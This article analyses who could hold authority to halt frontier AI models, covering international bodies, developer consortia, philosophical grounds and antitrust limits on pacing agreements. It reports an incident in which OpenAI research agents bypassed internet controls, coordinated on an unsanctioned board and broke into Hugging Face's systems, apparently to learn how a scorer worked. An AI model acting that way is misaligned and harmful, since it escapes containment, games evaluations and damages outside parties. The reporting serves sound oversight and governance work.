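# Collective authority to intervene in frontier AI: international bodies and developer consortia

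## What it means to intervene in an AI model, and who can do it now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. A handful of companies build such models, and each company decides, within the laws of the places where it works, when to train a model, how to use it and when to sell it. Collective authority over frontier AI would be a right to overrule those decisions, held by a group or its organs rather than by any single member. The group could be, for instance, a body of states or an association of developers. As of December 2026, most forms of this authority are only proposals.

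Suppose a company is running a model in its data centre, and testers have seen the model break into computers outside its task. The company believes it can manage the problem and carries on. Who else may stop the model currently depends on the country, whether the model is already on sale, and whether anyone outside the company knows about the danger.

### Training, weights and release

Training produces a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well at the tasks its developer sets. The first stage, pretraining, uses huge collections of text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Training requires compute, which means specialised chips and time on them. Once training ends, anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model.

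Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, by its staff or in its systems. Release makes the model available to outsiders. A developer that releases a model through a service it hosts keeps the weights and can switch the model off. If it publishes the weights (open weights), it cannot switch off the model everywhere, because anyone may have copied the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

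### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to intervene in several of its own models while testing how well they could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators judged that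 the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company began stopping the test runs that day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It then quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy.

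Both accounts have limits. The METR team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI by invitation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from cuts the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The team did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the record of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. According to that record, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who dealt with a related security fault in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as an account of several missed warnings.

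The model was not on sale, so a power to intervene that was limited to public release would not have covered it. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the agents to itself only on 20 July. Until at least then, no outsider could have ordered the company to stop, whatever the law allowed, because no outsider knew the agents were OpenAI's. To act in such a case, a body needs information about what the developer is doing internally well before it needs the authority to halt anything.

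### Kinds of intervention, from mild to severe

An intervention is an act by an outside body that changes what a developer may do with a model. An order is a binding decision to intervene, unlike a recommendation, which the developer may ignore.

The mildest order requires a developer to hand over information, such as test results, safety plans or incident reports. Complying takes staff time and gives up some secrecy, but customers notice nothing. California already makes such demands. Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that a state law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

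A required test goes further because outsiders work on the model itself, and the developer has to give them access and time. It affects customers only if the release has to wait for the result. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that laboratories share models with a new standards body for review up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he wants this to be voluntary at first, and that passing the review could later become a condition of deployment in the US market. If it did, the review could be used to delay a release.

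When a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, and customers keep using the older model. The developer can still use the new model in-house, though, and much of the model's value may come from that use. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a halt (an order that stops training, internal use or public release for a time) covered internal use at such a company, it would slow nearly everything else the company does, including safety research. A narrower halt would bar only one use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on 30 November a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

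Halting training keeps a model from becoming more capable. Customers keep the products they have, while the developer loses research time and leaves capacity idle. Companies have paused training voluntarily. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the July incident and reported significant cost and delays, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses are evidence that a developer can survive stopping training for weeks, but little evidence of how it would respond to an outside order at a time it had not chosen.

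After release, more of the burden falls on customers, so the ranking can only be rough. Restricting one popular function may burden the developer less than a training halt would, but burden its customers much more. Under a restriction, the developer closes the model to some users, disables functions that businesses may rely on, or limits what agents may do. Withdrawal takes the whole model offline. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 to comply with a US government directive. Anthropic said the government's security concern did not warrant withdrawing them. The dispute also added to European distrust of American dominance in AI, which is understandable because foreign customers can lose a service through an order in which their own governments had no part.

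Destroying a model's weights means deleting every copy. It can't be reversed without paying to train the model again, and it leaves investigators with nothing to study. Quarantine, which OpenAI chose for its research model, keeps a model out of use and preserves it as evidence. Destruction seems to add little unless the main fear is that the weights will be stolen.

### Ability, legal power and moral right

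Saying that somebody "can" stop a model may mean that they have the practical means, that the law entitles them to order it, or that they would be justified in doing so. People often conflate these meanings when they argue about intervention, but any one can be true without the others.

An intruder who gains administrator access to a developer's machines has the ability to shut down the work running there, but neither the legal right nor a good reason to do so. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained that level of access to one of the company's own research clusters.

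A plan that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, presented in November shows how an official could have the legal power to intervene without the technical ability or a legitimate reason to do so. The newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that state officials could issue binding emergency orders to disable a model, and that an order would stay in effect while a court heard the company's appeal. According to the report behind the plan, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If the plan became law and an official used it against a harmless open-weights model as a favour to a competitor, the order would bind the developer until a court set it aside. The developer could not carry out the order because it would not control the copies, and the official would have had no legitimate reason to issue it.

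By mid-July, Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion on its own systems and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Few would deny that the victim of a continuing attack has a fair claim to see it stopped at the source, so Hugging Face had something close to a moral right to intervene. But it could not reach the machines on which the agents ran, and it had no legal power to command a company it could not identify.

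The June directive against Anthropic is a mixed case, because the government had the means to make Anthropic comply, but Anthropic disputed the justification. Some draft laws try to secure both the means and the legal power to intervene. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and allow the US Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

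### Who holds a power today

The developer is the first party that can intervene in a model, but its control is less automatic than it sounds. After July, OpenAI had to write clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes. The leading companies could in theory slow their models at any time (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but competition discourages each of them from doing so. In the summer, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition that acknowledges this pressure and asks the US government to back an international framework.

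National governments can intervene, as the June directive shows, but the United States has no general statute for such orders. Tam notes that several bipartisan proposals include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. The sponsors disagree about who should decide. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order over development, deployment and internal use, a scope wide enough to have covered OpenAI's research model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaves the decision to a judge in Washington, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

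A national order binds only those the state can reach, which is the main reason to look for an authority with wider reach. One candidate is an international body, which states create and to which they delegate powers for use within set limits. The European Union has powers over models on its own market, but no other international body has a power designed for stopping a frontier model. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency.

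A developer consortium is a group of AI companies bound by an agreement or by membership of a common body. It has authority only over its members, and only because they consent to it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch such a consortium, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to the whole approach because a few powerful laboratories from one country would set the limits for everyone.

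The remaining candidate is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a public authority. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokers. A public supervisor can give an SRO legal force that a consortium lacks, but Hassabis did not explain how a body based in the United States would compel Chinese developers to comply.

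In the table, "in force" means the holder can use the power now. "Announced" means the companies have made a public commitment or said they are building the body. "Proposed" means someone has argued for the power or drafted a bill. National governments appear for comparison.

| Possible holder | What it can order, or would be able to order | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International body | EU: measures against models on its own market | In force |
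| International body | Worldwide AI agency: powers not yet settled | Proposed |
| Developer consortium | Paris Call: no orders; each company promises to shut down its own failing systems | Announced |
| Developer consortium | Standards Authority for Frontier AI: no power to halt a model made public | Announced |
| Industry body under public supervision | Hassabis plan: review before release, later a condition of US deployment | Proposed |
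| National government (US) | Withdrawal, as in the June directive | In force |
| National government (US) | Emergency orders over training, internal use and release | Proposed |

The Paris Call of November 2026 is the closest thing to a collective promise to stop a model. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six states and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, among the signatories. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, partly to "formulate collective responses to emerging threats". In the joint text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But each company still decides about its own models.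 BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks enforcement power.

The White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US administration and six companies, includes Google and Meta. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors are to monitor model safety. None of the milestones the White House listed would let an auditor or another signatory stop a model.

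## Where a group's right to intervene could come from

Anyone who wants to give a group the right to stop a developer's model has to explain why that right would bind the developer, especially one that objects. There are four possible grounds: the developer consented, its model threatens grave harm to other people, the group is a better judge of the danger than the developer is, or states delegated to the group some of their existing power over companies. A proposal can rest on several of these grounds at once, but they apply to different companies, so a design that works well for members may give the group no right over a company that did not join.

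### Consent of the developer

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that groups have any special authority. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights and that no person or group may do certain things to them. Nozick imagines people without a government who join private associations for protection. He argues that an association has only the rights its members transfer to it, and that "no new rights and powers arise" when people combine. Two people can sometimes do together what neither could do alone, as when each owns half of a building and they agree to close all of it, but each contributes a right they already had. Nobody has a right of the form "you may do this if 51 percent of the others agree", so a majority vote adds no authority by itself.

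Applied to AI, the argument starts with a single company, which may stop its own model because it controls the weights and the chips. It may also promise to stop the model when someone else tells it to. If several companies make that promise to a common body, the body may halt any member's model. The members can also agree to decide by majority vote, and the result binds even those that voted against it, because they accepted the voting rule when they joined. But no member had a right to stop another company's model, so none could transfer such a right to the body. A consortium therefore gains no right over a company that has not joined, however many members it has.

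Nozick was writing about persons, and one can fairly object that a company's freedom to train models is a legal privilege, not a natural right. But this objection mostly supports intervention by states, because they make company law, and it gives a company's competitors no authority to intervene.

Consent justifies only some interventions, even against members. A company that agreed to tests before release has not agreed to a halt on internal use. Its consent cannot cancel the rights of customers who have paid for a service, and competition law may forbid companies to make such a promise to each other. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart held that you may compel someone to meet an obligation they owe you, but Nozick rejects this as a general rule. If Nozick is right, the words "members shall comply" alone do not settle whether the body may switch off a member's machines, so the founders would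 do better to write the means of enforcement into the agreement.

Members might still argue that an outsider owes them something. They have slowed down to their own disadvantage, and the outsider enjoys a safer world and perhaps a larger market. Hart and John Rawls defended a principle of fairness that would support them, under which people who restrain themselves in a just and mutually beneficial scheme have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Nozick answers with an example in which neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to run the entertainment. When your turn comes, you have enjoyed it for 138 days. He thinks you do not owe them the day, because other people cannot place you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never asked for. You might also be refusing because you want them to adopt a different scheme.

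The story seems right about entertainment, but it only partly applies to AI. If you refuse your day, your neighbours miss some music, whereas a developer that refuses to slow down may put others in danger. So if a developer outside the group owes its members restraint, the reason is more likely the harm it could do to them than the benefit it has received from them.

### Prevention of grave harm to others

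People may stop an attack without the attacker's agreement, as Hugging Face could have claimed in July, so this justification also applies to those outside the group. Intervention is harder to justify when a model hasn't harmed anyone yet and might never do so.

Nozick describes three ways to treat a risky act. Others may prohibit it and punish it even if it turns out harmless, permit it if the actor compensates anyone actually harmed, or require the actor to compensate everyone exposed to the risk. Compensation afterwards is often the more liberal choice, but he lists reasons for prohibition that are relevant to a very dangerous model. People fear some acts even when they expect full compensation, some injuries cannot be compensated, and the person responsible may be unable to pay.

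He does not say how probable the harm must be. He also sees no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set a limit on expected harm (probability multiplied by size) above which an act is prohibited. In that tradition, even stealing a penny violates a right. If the limit were a penny, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million dollars of damage would exceed it a hundredfold, and hardly any industry could operate. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the theory to stop a model, because most disputes over frontier models are about how likely the harm is.

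Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who gain safety by prohibiting a risky act must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive but might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Driving is a normal part of life, so those who forbid it owe the person something, such as the cost of taxis. But a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing when they stop him from using an efficient but dangerous process, because he loses only his most profitable option and is no worse off than people normally are.

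A large AI developer looks more like the factory owner than the driver, since it can go on selling its existing models. But Nozick assumes that the other firms' best options happen not to be dangerous. If the companies behind the prohibition kept training similar models, they would be reserving a dangerous and profitable activity for themselves, and the comparison with the factory owner would no longer excuse them from compensating the developer. A small company with no other business has a better claim, because Nozick allows that a person who loses their only way to earn a living should perhaps be compensated. The compensation would not include whatever either developer could have extracted by refusing to stop, so a company that announced a reckless training run in order to be bought off could claim little or nothing.

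Pacing agreements (agreements among developers to slow or pause the development of more capable models) raise a further difficulty. Suppose each of ten companies runs a tolerable risk, but the ten risks together are too large. Nozick accepts that other people may act together to limit the total, but denies that anyone is entitled to choose which of the ten may continue. The companies could decide among themselves, for instance by drawing lots for permits, but each would gain by staying out, because the others would probably reduce their combined risk enough for it to continue without making the total too large. Even if the holdout did make the total too large, he sees no ground for stopping it rather than one of the others. On this view, it is much easier to justify stopping an outsider whose model is dangerous in itself than one whose model adds too much risk only in combination with others.

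Somebody must also judge how dangerous a developer's conduct is. Nozick discusses a similar problem about private courts, asking when one group may forbid another to use its own method of deciding guilt. He holds that a group may forbid a far more dangerous method, but not one with a slightly higher risk of error, since every method is slightly riskier than some other. No group may insist that others get its approval in advance, but each person may demand evidence that a method about to be used on them is reliable. By analogy, a consortium might object to a developer that trains powerful agents with no containment, but it could not object to a safety plan slightly weaker than its own or require companies that never joined to get its licence.

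An outsider may in turn ask for proof that the consortium's tests are reliable before it accepts their result. Nozick doubts that any procedure will settle the dispute if each side sincerely believes that the other's method is the dangerous one.

Many philosophers reject Nozick's wider theory. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that his attempt to derive a state from natural rights fails at every step. That would not help a consortium, because Nozick used the argument about risk to explain how a private association could come to rule people who had never joined it. Without that argument, his starting point gives a consortium even less authority over outsiders.

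### The body's better judgement

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, instead began by asking what could justify one person in submitting to the will of another. His answer, which he revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority*, is the service conception of authority. Under this conception, authority is justified when it serves the people subject to it by helping them act on reasons they already have.

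*The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that people would conform better to the reasons that apply to them anyway if they let the authority's commands guide them. The second, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse presumably fails the second condition, even if someone else would choose better.

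A developer already has a reason not to run agents that break into other people's computers. The first condition holds if the developer would avoid this more reliably by following an evaluator's orders than by trusting its own staff. The second should hold too, since the safety of strangers matters more than a company's wish to decide for itself. Neither condition would give the evaluator authority over prices or research topics.

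An outside body might do better, since OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs before the July attack and every developer is under commercial pressure to read doubtful results favourably. A common body may also solve a problem that no company can solve alone. If each developer has good reason to slow down only when its rivals do, they may all keep racing when each decides separately. An order to all of them could let each slow down, as it already had reason to do. Neither argument depends on membership, so this basis for a right to intervene would seem to apply to every developer in the world.

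Raz's normal justification thesis grants authority too widely. A rival's safety team might understand a company's model better than the company does, but that would not entitle the rival to give orders. Two evaluators might both judge better than the developer and issue contradictory commands, and the developer could not use the thesis to choose between them. Raz considers the objection that political authority needs a special bond between the government and the governed, which his service conception leaves out, and asks whether consent or membership of a political community could supply it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. An expert panel might regulate AI better than an elected parliament would, but few people would conclude that the panel may overrule the parliament.

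The people subject to an authority must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani uses this condition to criticise Raz's account in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An AI body may struggle to meet the condition in practice, because it may have to keep its most alarming test results secret to avoid helping attackers or exposing a company's methods. A developer that cannot see the results has little way of knowing that the body's judgement is better than its own.

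Better judgement is therefore a good reason to give a power to one body rather than another, but it does not create that power or, on its own, bind anyone.

### Delegation by states

States, unlike companies, can already command a company without its consent, as the US government did with Anthropic in June. They can delegate part of this power to an international organisation by treaty, and a company in a member state cannot then claim exemption because it did not sign. States can also delegate power to private bodies, within limits set by US constitutional law. But a government can delegate only the powers it has, so the United States would probably need new legislation before it could carry out an international order to halt training.

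An international organisation has the powers its treaty confers, and may also have implied powers that the treaty does not mention. The leading authority on implied powers is the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. After the murder of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring its agents. The UN Charter did not provide for such claims, but the court held that the UN must have the powers essential to performing its duties, and that it could not send agents on dangerous missions without being able to protect them. Judge Green Hackworth dissented in part and wanted to limit implied powers to those necessary for using a power the treaty expressly grants.

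Suppose a treaty set up an AI agency to evaluate frontier models and warn governments of dangers. The treaty could plausibly imply a power to ask member states for test results, since the agency could hardly evaluate anything without them. A power to halt training is much harder to imply, because the agency can evaluate and warn without it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons, because it found that the question fell outside the organisation's functions. States that want an agency to be able to order halts should say so in the treaty, and say whether the power covers internal use.

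Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the parties to a treaty can create an obligation for an outside state only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. Even the UN Security Council can bind nearly every state only because nearly every state has joined the UN. In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring its claim even against a non-member state. The opinion is sometimes read more broadly, but it recognised only the UN's standing to make a claim and did not give the UN a general right to command non-members.

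Treaties normally bind companies only through states. When a treaty organisation makes a decision, member states have a duty to carry it out, and national law then binds the company. The European Union is an exception, because some of its rules bind companies directly. If the developer's home state is not a member, the other states can still act within their own territory by banning the model from their markets or stopping companies there from selling chips to the developer. These measures may persuade the developer to stop training, but they do not legally require it to, and it may accept the losses instead.

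A body with lawful powers may still lack the moral standing to use them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy as a right to rule, which means that officials are justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that those subject to the rules have reason to follow even the ones they disapprove of. They argue that the consent of states cannot guarantee legitimacy, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have none to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may join an institution such as the World Trade Organization only because staying out would do it too much harm, and voters have less control over officials with each further step of delegation. Buchanan and Keohane also reject requiring global democracy, because no worldwide political community exists that could sustain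 it.

Buchanan and Keohane's own standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They treat this consent as a strong presumption, not an absolute requirement. The institution must also not persist in serious injustice, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and must follow its declared procedures and goals. Outsiders can seldom check all this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane also ask the institution to publish information, justify its more controversial decisions and let people contest whom it answers to. They compare an institution that refuses to do this with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. They allow exceptions to transparency, and an AI agency would have reasons for some secrecy, but it would have to defend each exception.

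Many people affected by an AI agency's decisions would have no representative in it and would never have agreed to it. They could lose a useful service if the agency ordered a halt, or be harmed if it failed to order one. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and that, because democracies tend to be richer, a body that depends on their consent may work against the world's poorest people. They rely on independent organisations to gather information and press the interests of those left out, rather than requiring everyone affected to take part.

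Being able to complain is much less than having a share in the decision, so the objection stands. But it applies at least as strongly to a developer, which exposes the same people to risk without asking them. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor based on free and fair agreement. If this is right, the lack of consent weakens an agency's claim to a right to intervene but does not defeat it, and is a reason to keep the agency's powers narrow.

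A developer consortium fits this standard badly because it can form without any state's consent. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, asks whether the requirements differ for private institutions and proposes that they depend partly on which communities must accept the institution's authority. For a consortium that wants influence beyond its members, those communities include governments and other developers. Cohere's objection to rules written by a few American laboratories suggests that their acceptance will be hard to get.

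### Three developers and a fourth that never joined

Suppose three developers have signed a pacing agreement and created a body with the authority to halt any member's training. A fourth company, in another country, never joined. It is training a model that the three believe will be able to break into well-defended computer systems, and they want to stop the training.

The three companies' consent gives them no authority over the fourth, which has not joined the agreement. Their body can halt their own models. Each of the three may also refuse to sell the outsider computing capacity, if its contracts allow, because it could do so before the agreement. If they refuse together, they may break competition law. They can also offer to pay the outsider to stop, or invite it to join.

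Preventing harm may give the three a right to intervene, depending on the facts. If the outsider's agents are already attacking other people's systems, the victims may defend themselves, and the three may help by blocking traffic and sharing what they know. That right would exist without a consortium, but it would not make it lawful to break into the outsider's data centre, which would be a crime in most countries. If the model is still in training and has attacked nobody, the three need evidence that it is far more dangerous than their own work. They are poorly placed to complain if they are still training comparable models. Having stopped would strengthen their position, but they would also gain commercially if the outsider stopped, so others have reason to check their evidence.

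The three competitors may well understand the danger better than the outsider does. Their knowledge gives the outsider a reason to listen, provided it can examine their findings, but does not entitle them to give it orders.

A state can order the outsider to stop training if it has authority over the company under its own law. If the outsider's home state has joined a treaty that lets an agency halt training, the agency can direct that state to act, even if the company has refused to join the consortium. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. The three can give their evidence to the outsider's home government and ask it to use whatever powers it has, and can ask their own governments to close their markets to the model. If the home government refuses, nobody in this example has the right to order the outsider to stop, and the three have to decide whether to keep their own models on hold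 while the outsider continues training.

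## Agreements among developers to slow or stop, and competition law

The three developers in the last example had already agreed to let a common body halt their training. No real developers have announced such an agreement. Several developers have said since June 2026 that they want to slow down, preferably together, but the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law against cartels, may prohibit them from agreeing to do so.

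### The terms of a pacing agreement

The parties to a pacing agreement have to decide who joins, what to limit, what event starts the limit, how to check on one another, how to penalise a member that cheats, and when the limit ends.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts a demanding condition for a pause that Anthropic set in a June essay about AI systems that build their own successors. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. Two or three companies could agree more easily, but everyone else could then catch up with them.

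Members could limit the compute they use for training, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI. The law firm Holland & Knight identifies all three in the proposals Dario Amodei made in September. Compliance with a compute cap is fairly easy to measure, but a company that discovers a better training method can still build a more capable model without exceeding the cap. A ban on using a new model for research is harder to police because it applies to the staff's daily work.

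The limit could take effect on a fixed date or after a certain test result. In an example from Holland & Knight, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified alignment checks before development continued. These checks test whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

Members also need a way to monitor one another's AI development, probably through an outsider. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore estimate a developer's pace when it cooperates, as Anthropic did by inviting METR, but finding a training run that a company wanted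 to hide would be much harder.

A member that breaks the agreement might face public exposure, a financial penalty or expulsion. If the pause ends on a fixed date, everyone can check when it is over, but the date may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. If the pause lasts until the models are safe, members may never agree that they are.

### Coordinated Pausing, an early design

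Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
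3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and the developers put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume work only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with each other to commission outside tests, report failures and pause. In the mutual-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause similar work when one model fails. Under pausing requirements, the law requires developers to pause.

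The effect of such an agreement depends largely on what counts as a similar model. Frontier models resemble one another, so under a broad definition the whole industry would have to stop whenever one company failed a test. Under a narrow definition, rivals could carry on with models that might have the same fault.

Developers have since adopted parts of the scheme. They test for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI paused work on its own models after the Hugging Face incident and again in September. But no company promised in its 2026 statements to stop if a rival's model failed, so the pauses were not coordinated. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked for something simpler, a six-month pause in training by all laboratories. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

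### What the companies offered in 2026

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was a prediction rather than a promise, and Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would still need a trigger, an end and someone to adjudicate. That same month, Amodei asked for the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

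The AI employees' July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools to slow automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and it committed no company to anything. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, but not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

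*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. It also called on governments to require the same of other developers. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, is a task for states. Amodei wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

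Three rivals answered the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly endorsed the proposals. The reported replies fall well short of a pacing agreement because they include no training limit, date or penalty.

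Anthropic went further on 30 November, again on its own. It delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also introduced an experimental waiting period. Business Standard reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Embedded evaluators had begun work by 30 November. Anthropic can still reverse any of these measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them first steps, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

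Amodei asked Congress for much more. Besides the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, he wanted the government to have the power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The legal wait would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself. That difference makes sense if a company loses more by waiting alone than by waiting alongside its rivals, but it also shows how little to expect from voluntary measures. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It is unclear whether Anthropic still stands by its June offer to pause if other developers did.

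On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety improves. It also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI itself took one concrete step by publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it had to pick from ten equally likely ones, so lower is better.

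Altman and Brockman want a shared standard based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. The other evaluations are needed because a model's perplexity does not show whether it can break into a computer. Perplexity figures are also comparable only if companies test on the same text in the same way. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. They did not say what finding would make OpenAI stop. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

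### Why a slowdown can break US law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to keep companies competing for customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, Section 1 would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts decide what is unreasonable in two main ways. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning automatically, because they nearly always harm customers. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, and courts will not consider the reasons for them. Courts assess most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants may answer with benefits to competition, and the plaintiff may then show that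 a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

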